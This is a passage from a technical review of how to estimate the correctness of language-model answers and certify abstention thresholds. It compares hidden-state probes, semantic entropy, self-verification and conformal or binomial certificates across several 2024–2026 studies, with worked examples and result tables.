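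All these miss rates are surprisingly far below 30%. If no scores are tied, the average miss rate should, by the ranking argument, be within 1/(N + 1) of the target, which is a small fraction of a percentage point with about 2,000 calibration questions. Ties could explain the gap, since the layer-wise formula produces many of them when unanimous answers all score 0.5. Filtering out difficult questions could also lower the rate. In either case, a miss rate of 19% at a 30% target is not an advantage in itself, because an operator who accepted 30% could have used smaller sets.

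### What produced the improvement

The cross-subject comparison changes several things at once. SConU-Pro filters out questions, while the published steps of the layer-wise method include no filter. The layer-wise score also subtracts the model's preference for an answer when the question is left out. Part of that correction needs no hidden states, because the last layer's probabilities are the model's output. Wang, Kuang and colleagues report no version that uses only the last layer, only the internal half or only the frequency half. Any of these changes could account for much of the gain, so the result is weak evidence that the earlier layers matter.

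Kim and colleagues compared using all layers with using only the last one to classify whether questions were answerable. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, the all-layer method classified 75% to 76% of questions correctly, compared with 52% to 59% for a probing method applied to the last layer. On Natural Questions the difference was only about one percentage point. The last layer is also a weak baseline, since Azaria and Mitchell's probe did better on a middle layer.

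The most important missing comparison is with a trained correctness probe on the same subject pairs. A plain sum weights every layer equally, whereas a probe can learn which layers and directions matter. Kim and colleagues concede that their untrained score may do worse than supervised methods. But a probe trained on psychology may learn patterns that don't apply to chemistry. Vazhentsev and colleagues' trained score lost most of its usefulness on TruthfulQA when its training questions came from other datasets. The untrained score avoids that risk, but it requires access to the model's internals and up to 50 samples per question, so it doesn't avoid the computation that sampling requires.

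Exchangeability can also break without a change of subject. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the questions the same and varied the temperature (the randomness of sampling) and the quantization (the numerical precision of the model's weights). Across eight small models and four datasets, testing under the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the prediction sets would be after the settings changed.

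## Combining a correctness probe with entropy

A correctness probe usually ranks answers better than token probabilities do on questions like those in its training set, but often no better than semantic entropy does. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues therefore combined a probe with entropy in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options).

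### Wrong answers with zero entropy

Phillips and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question. With Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, the samples agreed so closely on many questions that semantic entropy was at or near zero. The model still got some of these questions wrong, and no entropy threshold can separate those errors from correct answers that have the same entropy.

Suppose 80 of 150 answers have zero entropy and 12 of the 80 are wrong. Even the strictest entropy threshold accepts all 80, so selective error can't fall below 15%. If a probe ranks those 80 answers and two of its top 40 are wrong, the system could give only those 40, with a selective error of 5%.

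How much this matters depends on the model and the sampling temperature. Semantic entropy alone brought Llama 3.2 3B's selective error on TriviaQA below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions. None of the entropy scores did the same for Ministral 8B on BioASQ. In tests on a Mistral model, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found even more low-entropy errors at temperature 0.5 than at 1.

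### Training the probe and adding entropy

Each dataset had 1,000 questions, with 700 for training, 150 for calibration and 150 for testing, and a language model graded the answers. The probe is a regularised logistic regression on the hidden state of the last prompt token. Cross-validation on the training questions picked the layer. A second logistic regression then turns two numbers into one risk score:

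risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·u + b·(1 − p) + c)))

Here u is the entropy, p is the probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The system abstains when the risk is above a threshold.

Each cell in the table gives the AUROCs for semantic entropy alone, the probe alone and the combination, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
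| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88, 0.81, 0.86 | 0.74, 0.67, 0.70 | 0.69, 0.64, 0.67 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.72, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.67, 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.79 | 0.78, 0.75, 0.76 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.79 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.81, 0.76, 0.79 | 0.77, 0.57, 0.63 |

Phillips and colleagues write that the combination consistently improves AUROC over entropy, but their results don't support this for semantic entropy. The combination beat semantic entropy in only five of the 12 cases, and the probe alone beat it in three. The probe beat the average log-probability of the answer's tokens in ten cases. With only 150 test questions per dataset, many of these differences could be due to chance.

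Phillips and colleagues may have weakened the combination by the way they trained it. They trained the second regression on the probe's predictions for its own training questions, where a probe with thousands of weights looks more accurate than it is, so the regression would rely on the probe too heavily. They call the resulting bias mild, but Ministral's results on MedicalQA suggest otherwise. Entropy alone scored 0.77 there, and adding a nearly useless probe lowered the score to 0.63. The usual remedy is to train the second regression on predictions for questions the probe hasn't seen.

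### Equal AUROC, different answer rates

AUROC weighs a correct answer against a wrong one wherever they fall in the ranking, whereas an operator with a strict error limit cares mostly about the top. Take 20 answers, of which 16 are right, and two scores that rank them as follows, from most to least confident:

- Score A: 1 wrong, 16 right, 3 wrong
- Score B: 12 right, 4 wrong, 4 right

Pairing each of the 16 right answers with each of the four errors gives 64 pairs. Score A ranks the right answer higher in 48 of them, because all 16 right answers rank above the three lowest-ranked errors and none ranks above the highest-ranked error. Score B also does so in 48, because 12 right answers rank above each of the four errors. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 0.75, but they allow very different answer rates.

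| Limit on selective error | Answer rate, score A | Answer rate, score B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 85% | 65% |

Score A can't meet the 5% limit because its most confident answer is wrong, and the next 16 answers, all right, only bring the error rate down to one in 17, or about 5.9%. A 10% limit leaves room for that error, and score A is then the better choice.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show what AUROC does determine. If a is the model's accuracy, then joint error averaged over all answer rates is

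(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

This is 6% for both scores in the example. Two scores with equal AUROC on the same answers therefore have equal joint error on average, but their selective error at a particular answer rate can differ.

Researchers disagree about what to use instead. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommended averaging selective error over all answer rates. Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to a few very confident errors, because an error at the top of the ranking counts at every answer rate. In the example, the average is about 20% for score A and 8% for score B, even though the model answers more questions with score A at the 10% limit. In one of their image classification tests, a handful of such errors reversed the order of two methods, and those images were ambiguous or mislabelled. If the labels are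 right, an operator with a strict limit needs to worry about confident errors. The answer rate at the operator's limit is more useful than any of these averages.

### Performance at low error targets

Phillips and colleagues also argue that AUROC is not enough, and they report two other measures. Excess selective error is how far selective error lies above that of a perfect ranking, averaged over all answer rates. The target gap is how far selective error on the test questions is from a target, in either direction, when they pick the threshold for that target on the calibration questions. They use targets between 5% and 30%.

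The table gives averages over the four models in percentage points, and lower values are better. The method in the last column replaces semantic entropy with a second probe's prediction of it.

| Dataset | Measure | Entropy | Probe | Probe and entropy | Probe and entropy probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Excess error | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| | Target gap | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| BioASQ | Excess error | 16 | 19 | 16 | 17 |
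| | Target gap | 11 | 22 | 16 | 18 |
| MedicalQA | Excess error | 21 | 24 | 22 | 23 |
| | Target gap | 41 | 49 | 49 | 50 |

Adding the probe helped on TriviaQA but brought no clear benefit on the two medical datasets. The last column is more encouraging for operators who can't use sampling, because two linear probes that read only the prompt came within three percentage points of ten-sample entropy on excess error and did slightly better on TriviaQA.

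The large target gaps are misleading because a system that answers nothing is scored with the model's base error instead of a selective error. Gemma is wrong on 83% of MedicalQA, so abstaining on every question gives a gap of about 65 points. The probe and the combination both have a gap of 66 points there, so they evidently answered nothing at any target. Answering nothing is unhelpful, but it does not break the error limit. Qwen's 39-point gap on BioASQ with either score is also close to the value for total abstention.

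Ministral on BioASQ is the clearest case of a gain at low targets. The entropy scores got below 15% selective error only at trivial answer rates, while the combinations did so at higher ones. Excess error fell from 13 points with semantic entropy to 11 with the combination, compared with 15 for the probe alone. But AUROC also fell, from 0.81 to 0.79, so choosing by AUROC would have meant using semantic entropy, which did worse at strict limits. Over the whole range of targets, the gap shrank by only one point.

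### When all the samples agree

In a larger experiment, reported in *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) directly studied errors that the model repeats. Wang gave three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which asks for calculations based on company filings. The probe was a logistic regression on the average hidden state of the written answer, two thirds of the way through the network. Wang sampled eight more answers per question and called an answer confident if all eight agreed with it. Qwen3-8B was confident on 82% of the questions, and 23% of those answers were wrong.

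| Model | Probe, confident answers | Best output score, confident answers | Probe, all answers | Agreement, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The output scores in the third column are token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answer. A classifier trained on all of these scores together did little better than the individual scores, so the probe's lead isn't just a result of being trained on labels. The probe's lead over the output scores was largest on calculation mistakes and wrong signs. On TAT-QA, a smaller financial dataset, the probe had no clear lead.

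Part of the probe's AUROC doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training. In a pilot with 800 questions, the same kind of probe reached 0.63 on the hidden states of a network with random weights, because those states still reflect the wording of the text. Llama's 0.70 is modest compared with that baseline.

Both studies found that agreement between samples worked better than a probe for Llama and worse for Qwen, although they used different model versions and tasks. An operator should test both scores on their model before choosing one.

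Other comparisons found a smaller gap between probes and output-based confidence. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear probe and the best output-based confidence measure had Brier scores of 0.184 and 0.187 after recalibration. The Brier score is the mean squared error of the estimated probabilities, so lower is better. For Gemma 3 27B on multiple-choice questions, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.62 for output confidence and 0.59 for a probe of the hidden state just before the model chose an option.

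### Judging confidence by the value of decisions

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, set the threshold from the penalties for errors instead of from an error limit. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −9 and abstaining scores 0. If an answer is correct with probability p, giving it scores p − 9(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The threshold, u, is therefore 0.9.

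Their measure, EURO, compares the value of the system's decisions with the value of perfect ones:

EURO = ((1 − u) × correct answers given + u × wrong answers withheld) / ((1 − u) × all correct + u × all wrong)

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct and u is 0.9. A system that gives 30 correct answers and two wrong ones, and abstains on the rest, scores (3 + 34.2)/(6 + 36), or 0.89. A system that always abstains scores 0.86, so small differences in score matter when errors are penalized heavily.

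The confidence estimate comes from a random forest, which averages the votes of 500 decision trees. In the version shown below, its inputs are the token probability of the output and 20 summary numbers from each layer's activations. The baseline recalibrates the token probability alone. Subramani and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, on writing software tool calls (APIGen) and on summarising scientific papers (SciTLDR). Each cell gives two averages of EURO, the first over all thresholds and the second over thresholds above two thirds.

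| Task | Token probability | Recalibrated | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.72, 0.54 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.77 |
| APIGen | 0.53, 0.80 | 0.78, 0.82 | 0.88, 0.88 |
| SciTLDR | 0.66, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.92 | 0.78, 0.92 |

The gain on tool calls is large, but the baseline was very weak. Giving every output the same probability, equal to the average accuracy in training, also scored 0.78, so recalibrated token probabilities had almost no value for choosing which tool calls to trust. On summaries, activations added hardly anything. Subramani and colleagues didn't test sampling or self-checks, which might have been stronger baselines. However, their method needs few labels. On tool calls with Gemma 3 12B, activation-based estimates trained on 25 examples did better than the recalibrated baselines trained on 1,000.

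### Asking the model to check its answer

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested self-verification, in which the model sees its own answer and judges it true or false. The score is the probability the model gives to "true". This takes one extra pass through the model but doesn't require hidden states, training labels or repeated samples.

Phalod compared it with two scores that need no second pass. Both add up the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, but one then divides the sum by the option's length. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B answered while keeping selective error within each limit on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

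| Dataset and limit | Length-adjusted | Self-verification | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 10% | 0.9% | 46.3% | 33.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, 20% | 2.6% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| TruthfulQA, 10% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 11.8% |
| TruthfulQA, 20% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% |

The jump from 0.9% to 46.3% overstates the benefit of self-verification, because the length-adjusted score is a poor baseline. Compared with the plain sum, self-verification gained 13 percentage points at the 10% limit on ARC-Challenge and nothing at 20%. On TruthfulQA, it barely helped at either limit. A model that gives a common misconception as its answer will probably also rate that answer as true.

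AUROC was also misleading for Phi-2, a smaller model. On ARC-Challenge, self-verification had a higher AUROC than the plain sum (0.76 against 0.69), but at the 20% limit the model answered only 32% of questions with self-verification and 41% with the plain sum. The two scores applied to different answers here, because the plain sum also chose its own option for each question. AUROC doesn't measure how often those choices were right.

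Self-verification did worse than the length-adjusted score for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B on both datasets. That model got only 28% of the ARC-Challenge questions right, close to guessing among four options, so we can learn little from this result about how well a reasoning model can check itself when it has room to reason. Phalod didn't test a probe, but Wang compared one with a similar self-check, and the probe had the higher AUROC for all three models on both datasets.

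### Thresholds without a certificate

None of these studies provides a threshold with a finite-sample guarantee. Phillips and colleagues say they do not claim conformal validity. Like Ashok and May, they treat the observed error rate on the calibration questions as the true rate, without correction. Suppose 60 of the 150 calibration answers pass a preset threshold and three are wrong. The observed error rate is 5%, but the Clopper-Pearson upper limit with δ = 0.10 is about 11%. Certifying a 5% error rate would require at least 45 passing answers, even if none were wrong.

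Phalod's answer rates come from the test results, so they show what the best threshold would have achieved in hindsight. Subramani and colleagues' threshold leads to the best decisions only if the estimated probabilities are accurate, and they don't prove a bound on how inaccurate those probabilities can be. An operator could still calibrate any of these scores on fresh labelled questions and certify the threshold, as Balaji did for a probe and for token probabilities.

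## Certifying a probe with fewer than 200 labelled problems

Balaji applied the same valid certificate to a probe, token probabilities and three other scores, and measured how many answers each score let through. The calibration sets were deliberately small because an operator may have only a hundred or so labels. A script can grade school maths cheaply, but many real tasks need an expert to grade every answer.

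### Five scores with the same labels

Balaji had seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, six of them from the Qwen family, write two to four solutions to each of 167 to 395 GSM8K problems. The models' accuracy ranged from 33% to 91%. Balaji used 30% of each model's problems for training, 40% (67 to 158 problems) for calibration and 30% for testing, and repeated this 1,000 times with different splits. Only about 5,300 of the study's roughly 37,000 graded solutions belong to this main comparison. The rest come from tests on other tasks and from drawing many solutions to the same problem.

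Each score is a regularised logistic regression, and only the inputs differ:

- Token probabilities: five summary statistics of the solution's log-probabilities.
- Probe: the hidden states from a middle layer.
- Decoded states, in two versions: 51 features that describe how the words decoded from the hidden states change between reasoning steps. One version uses the model's output matrix directly, and the other first applies a correction called the Jacobian lens.
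- Written text: nine features of sentence embeddings of the reasoning steps.

All five scores learn from the same graded solutions, so the probe can't win merely because it had labels and its rivals did not.

### The binomial test and its floor

The certificate goes back to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, who used it on image classifiers. If m calibration answers score above a threshold fixed in advance and e of them are wrong, the p-value is the probability of so few errors at a true error rate of exactly α:

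p = Σ C(m, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to e

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of m. The threshold passes if p ≤ δ. A threshold with a true error rate above α tends to produce more errors than this calculation assumes, so it passes with probability at most δ. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a threshold passes this test exactly when the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on its error rate is at or below α.

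The formula also shows how few labels are too few. With no errors at all, only the first term remains, and the threshold passes if (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ. This requires

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For α = δ = 0.10 the right-hand side is 21.9, so at least 22 accepted answers must all be correct. A search over 20 thresholds tests each one at δ/20 = 0.005, which raises the floor to 51. Every error raises it further:

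| Errors among accepted answers | Answers needed, one threshold | Answers needed, 20 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 |
| 3 | 65 | 106 |

At a 5% target, the search needs 104 accepted answers without an error, and accepted answers are only part of the labelled ones. Four of the seven models had fewer than 104 calibration problems in total. A looser target can also be hard to meet. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 9% of problems, so its 74 calibration problems contained about seven errors. To certify a 9% limit, a score would have to accept at least 58 of the 74 solutions, with all the errors among the 16 or fewer it rejected.

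A threshold that reaches the floor can still fail, as *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes about a certificate of the same kind. Priye and colleagues calculate that with a 10% target, δ = 0.05 and a true error rate of 5%, a single threshold needs 179 accepted answers for an 80% chance of passing. The requirement grows very quickly as the true error rate approaches the target. An operator who certifies 50 groups of questions at once needs 450 accepted answers per group at a true error rate of 5%, and 13,407 at 9%.

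Geifman and El-Yaniv had about 5,000 labelled images for calibration, enough to certify a 1% error limit with δ = 0.001 and still classify 79% of the test images.

A different formula wouldn't lower the floor, because no other non-randomised test of the error count at the same δ is more likely than the binomial test to pass a good threshold. Balaji compared the binomial test with two alternatives. With the target set at the base error, the average answer rate over all seven models and three of the scores was 21% with that test, 16% with a bound that combines two standard inequalities, and 9% with a bound based on betting.

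### How many more answers the probe allowed

The table gives average answer rates, first with token probabilities and then with the probe. A calibration set that yields no certificate counts as an answer rate of zero.

| Model | Calibration problems | Base error | Target at base error | Target at three quarters of base error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 158 | 64% | 22%, 49% | 0.7%, 6.3% |
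| Qwen3.5-4B | 154 | 16% | 39%, 72% | 11.3%, 39.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67 | 34% | 33%, 34% | 9.9%, 8.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 78 | 21% | 9%, 21% | 0.8%, 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 22% | 15%, 23% | 1.2%, 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 153 | 10% | 20%, 31% | 3.3%, 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74 | 9% | 2%, 4% | 0.2%, 0.4% |

At the base-error target, the probe had the higher answer rate on all seven models, by a geometric mean factor of 1.8, though the difference on OLMo-3-7B was negligible. This target is a weak test because a system that answers everything already meets it, and the certificate only has to confirm this.

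The lower target is more useful. The probe's average advantage was larger at that target, a factor of 3.1, but the average covers only six models, and token probabilities did slightly better on OLMo-3-7B. Most of the answer rates were also very low. The probe had a clear gain that an operator would notice only on Qwen3.5-4B, where the target was about 12%. Calibration produced a certificate in 62% of runs with the probe and 22% with token probabilities. In runs with a certificate, the system answered about 63% of problems with the probe and 51% with token probabilities, so the probe's advantage came mainly from producing certificates more often.

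Operators usually want to limit the error rate to a fixed value rather than to a fraction of the model's original error rate. With a 10% limit, Qwen3.5-4B answered an average of 15% of problems using the probe and 1.4% using token probabilities. With a 5% limit, no score let any model answer more than about 0.1% of problems on average.

To find where the probe's advantage came from, Balaji tried to predict its score using a linear combination of 119 features that a person can inspect, including all those used by the other four scores. The prediction had an average AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.75 for the probe. After subtracting this prediction from the probe's score, the remainder had an AUROC of 0.66, so the hidden states held information about correctness that the linear combination missed. A nonlinear combination might have captured more of it.

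The training sets were small too. For the most accurate model, they contained only 4 to 12 wrong solutions, and the other scores might catch up if there were more. The 1,000 runs don't solve this, because they reshuffle the same few hundred problems. All the certificates also come from one maths dataset, one prompt format and models far smaller than the leading ones.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* notes that such a certificate covers one declared configuration, and that reporting several gives no joint guarantee. If an operator copies the comparison by certifying all five scores on the same calibration set and keeps the one that passes, the chance of a bad threshold can be as high as 5δ rather than δ.

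*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports another small certificate with a similar problem. The paper tested whether internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, could sort statements into true, false and unknown. The questions had a fixed form and differed only in the country or other entity they named. Pooling the questions about capitals and official languages gave one error among 51 answered groups of questions, which puts an upper limit of 7.4% on the error rate at 90% confidence. But the researchers pooled those two topics after a third, currencies, had proved unreliable in the same data, so they don't present the certificate as a main result. Their hidden-state probes on a Qwen model separated known from unknown entities but were not certified.

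### The missing comparison with sampling

None of the five scores is based on agreement between sampled answers or on the model's check of its own solution. The results therefore show only that the probe beats token probabilities, which are often the weakest of the output-based scores.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tested a sampling method with a similar number of labels. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution votes for its final answer, weighted by a separate quality score. The system answers if the winner's share of the weighted vote is above a threshold calibrated on 200 problems. On GSM8K, 90.1% of the answers given were correct and the system abstained on less than 5% of problems, whereas a plain majority vote was right 82% of the time. Abstention alone can't explain that gain, because accuracy would have risen only to about 86%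 even if every abstention had replaced a wrong answer. The weights must also have changed some of the winning answers.

Average token probability worked less well than quality scores from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) or from a language model acting as judge. Conformal risk control guarantees a limit on expected joint error, which is weaker than a certificate, so these answer rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

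It's hard to guess how well agreement would have done under Balaji's certificate. Wang found, as did Phillips and colleagues, that agreement ranked answers worse than a probe did for Qwen models and better for Llama models, and six of Balaji's seven models are Qwen. Balaji later collected 32 solutions per problem for two of the models, which would have been enough to find out, but used them for a different test.

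### Why conformal selection stalls

Balaji also tried conformal selection, which picks the answers to accept from a batch by comparing their scores with those of wrong calibration answers. If the calibration set contains n₀ wrong answers, the smallest possible p-value in Balaji's version is 1/(n₀ + 1). Accepting k answers from a batch of m requires k p-values no larger than αk/m, so the procedure must accept at least m/(α(n₀ + 1)) answers or none. With 25 wrong calibration answers and α = 0.10, the minimum is 1/(0.10 × 26), or about 38% of the batch.

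At the base-error target, the method accepted nothing in 74% of runs, averaged over models and scores. It worked well only for Qwen3.5-0.8B, the least accurate model, which made about 108 errors on the calibration set. Qwen3-8B made only six or seven, and the minimum exceeded the number of solutions in the test set. The method is thus less likely to accept anything from a more accurate model, because such a model makes fewer errors to compare with and has a stricter target.

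Part of this difficulty comes from the choice of p-value. Gui and colleagues divide by the size of the whole calibration set plus one, while Balaji divides by the number of errors plus one. Both versions limit the same false discovery rate. With 154 calibration problems, of which 25 are wrong, the smallest nonzero share of the batch that Gui and colleagues' version could select would be 1/(0.10 × 155), or about 6%. Balaji's results therefore probably understate what conformal selection can do with few labels.

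### Valid certificates that are mostly wrong

With δ = 0.10, at most 10% of calibration sets may lead to a bad threshold (one whose true selective error is above the target), and total abstention counts as a success. But an operator only ever uses a threshold that calibration has issued. If this happens with probability P, then

P(bad | issued) = P(bad and issued) / P ≤ δ/P

When half of calibration sets yield a certificate, up to 20% of the issued certificates can be bad. When 10% or fewer do, all of them can be bad. Balaji calls this "validity by abstention" and gives the extreme example of a procedure that ignores the data, issues a threshold accepting every answer with probability δ, and otherwise abstains. This procedure is valid, but if the model's base error is above α, every threshold it issues is bad.

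*ProbeID* (2026), a method for checking that a software tool is the one its name indicates, instead limits joint error, the probability that a rule decides and is wrong, to δ. The paper similarly warns that a rule which rarely decides can be wrong far more often than δ when it does.

Test sets of 50 to 120 problems are too small to show whether a particular certificate is bad, so Balaji simulated scores with a known error rate. He drew scores for wrong answers from one bell curve and scores for right answers from another, shifted upwards far enough to give a chosen AUROC. The table shows three settings, each with 20,000 simulated calibration sets.

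| Base error | AUROC | Calibration problems | Target | Certificates issued | Bad among those issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 69% |

All three are well within the guarantee, since at most 0.3% of all calibration sets led to a bad threshold. In the last row, about 50 of the about 70 certificates were bad.

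The minimum number of accepted answers explains this. At an 11% target, a search over 20 thresholds needs at least 46 accepted answers out of 78, or about 60%. With this score, the true selective error at a 60% answer rate is also about 11%. Thresholds with error below the target exist, but they accept too few answers to pass. Those that accept enough have error close to the target, and they pass only when a calibration set happens to contain no errors among the accepted answers. For the same reason, the bad certificates missed the target only slightly, and half of them had a true error rate of about 12% or less.

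The problem in the simulation also appeared in the real data. With the target at three quarters of base error, calibration issued a certificate in at most 10% of runs for 15 of 21 combinations of model and score. Dong and Shinnou's agreement scores also had this problem with Vicuna-13B. Balaji recommends that anyone who reports a certificate's answer rate also report how often calibration issues one.

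### Starting the search above the floor

Most of the avoidable loss comes from dividing δ among 20 thresholds. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids this division with fixed-sequence testing, which Dong, Qin and Shah used for stopping rules. The method requires the thresholds to be fixed in advance.

Balaji cannot use this directly for two reasons. The thresholds in the standard search are calibration scores, so they are not fixed in advance. The natural order also starts with the strictest threshold, which accepts too few answers to pass even if they are all correct. For any target below 23%, a search that began with the nine highest-scoring solutions would always stop there.

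The modified procedure, called FS-floor, works as follows:

1. Use the training problems to set thresholds that accept 2%, 4%, 6% and so on of solutions.
2. Skip every threshold expected to accept fewer than c times the floor for a single test, where c is between 1 and 4.
3. Test the remaining thresholds from strict to loose, each at the full δ, and stop at the first failure.
4. Use the last threshold that passed, or abstain if none did.

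With 150 calibration problems and α = δ = 0.10, the floor is 22 accepted solutions. If c is 3, the search starts at the threshold that accepted 44% of training solutions, which should accept about 66 calibration solutions. The first test passes if at most three of these are wrong, which happens 58% of the time when the true error rate is 5%. At the same error rate, a search that started at the floor would pass its first test only 32% of the time, because all 22 solutions would have to be correct.

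A large c can also hurt, because the strict thresholds it skips might be the only good ones. Balaji chooses c for each model and score by simulating the procedure with the base error and AUROC measured on the training problems. If the simulation is inaccurate, the system answers fewer questions, but the guarantee still holds because Balaji uses no calibration labels to choose c.

The table gives averages over the seven models and three of the scores (token probabilities, the probe, and hidden states decoded with the Jacobian lens). Each cell shows the answer rate, then how often calibration produced a certificate.

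| Target | Standard search | FS-floor |
|---|---|---|
| Base error | 21%, 33% | 39%, 50% |
| Three quarters of base error | 5%, 10% | 16%, 28% |
| Half of base error | 0.4%, 1% | 3%, 7% |

FS-floor answered more problems than the standard search in all 21 combinations at every target. Reducing the standard search from 20 thresholds to five raised the median share of problems answered only from 5% to 7%. Testing just the starting threshold gave 10%, so the rest of FS-floor's gain comes from searching beyond that threshold.

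The extra answers use up more of the permitted risk. In simulations, up to 5.5% of calibration sets led to a bad threshold, compared with 0.3% for the standard search, but this is still within the 10% allowed. In settings where at least 40% of calibration sets yielded a certificate, 6% to 11% of those certificates were bad.

More labels help if the score is good. In a simulation with a 16% base error and a 12% target, about 200 calibration problems were usually enough for a certificate when the score had an AUROC of 0.76, and with about 500 the system could answer half of all questions. With an AUROC of 0.66, 3,000 problems were not enough to answer half. The same kind of simulation gave a rough forecast of how often each real model and score would obtain a certificate, which was off by 10 percentage points on average when the target was three quarters of the base error. An operator can therefore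 estimate whether a certificate is likely before paying for calibration labels.

### The same threshold on other tasks

With the target at base error, Balaji then applied the scores and thresholds from GSM8K unchanged to science questions, common-sense questions, logic puzzles and yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The guarantee does not extend to these questions.

In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, task and score, the model's base error on the new task was above the target. The error rate among accepted answers also exceeded the target in 40 of those 45. It never did in the other 27, where the base error was below the target, but this doesn't show that the thresholds worked, because the system would also have met the target by answering everything. Balaji split the cases by difficulty after collecting the data, but the pattern is so clear that this matters little.

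In the typical case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the model's overall error rate on the new task. The threshold barely lowered the error rate because a score fitted to maths solutions ranks other answers poorly. OLMo-3-7B's target error rate was 34%, but it got 63% of the logic puzzles wrong. The probe's thresholds accepted an average of 35% of its answers to the puzzles, and 62% of those were wrong. Errors on a harder task stayed within the target in five cases. In three of them, the score was based on token probabilities and the system answered no more than 5% of the questions.

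### Choosing the answer with the highest score

An operator who has a correctness score will be tempted to use it twice, first to pick the highest-scoring of many solutions to a problem and then to check that solution against the certified threshold. Choosing well can greatly improve accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested a model with about a billion parameters that solved 21% of GSM8K problems in one attempt. It solved 77% when a perfect judge chose among 32 attempts, but only 53% when 10% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it solved 29%, less than the 46% that a simple majority vote achieved.

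The certificate no longer applies after such a choice. It limits the average error rate of all solutions above the threshold, but the chosen solutions come from the very top of the range. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives exact formulas for the accuracy of the chosen answer, which depends increasingly on how reliable the highest scores are as the number of attempts grows. Suppose solutions are distributed like this:

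| Score | Share of solutions | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 30% |
| Medium | 45% | 5% |
| Low (below the threshold) | 50% | 40% |

Among single solutions above the threshold, 7.5% are wrong. With 32 independent solutions to each problem, at least one has a high score 81% of the time, and the system picks a high-scoring one. Those picks are wrong 30% of the time, and its other picks are wrong 5% of the time, so the error rate rises to 0.81 × 30% + 0.19 × 5%, or about 25%. Choosing by score would have lowered the error rate if high-scoring solutions had been the most reliable.

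A score can also be better at comparing different problems, as abstention requires, than at choosing among solutions to the same problem. For scored software fixes, Iyengar found an AUROC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within a task. The pooled figure was higher because easier tasks tended to get higher scores.

Balaji tested the effect on two models, using 149 new problems for one and 243 for the other, with 32 solutions to each problem. Balaji calibrated on single solutions from half of the problems and took the chosen solutions from the other half. The table gives the error rate among accepted solutions as a multiple of the target.

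| Model and score | Certificates issued | One solution | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 14% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

For the probe on Qwen3-4B, which had a target error rate of 10%, the error rate rose from about 9% to 15%. Counting failures over all runs would not have revealed this. The test error exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of runs, because most runs produced no certificate and so accepted no answers. The exact multiples are uncertain because they come from few certificates and only two models.

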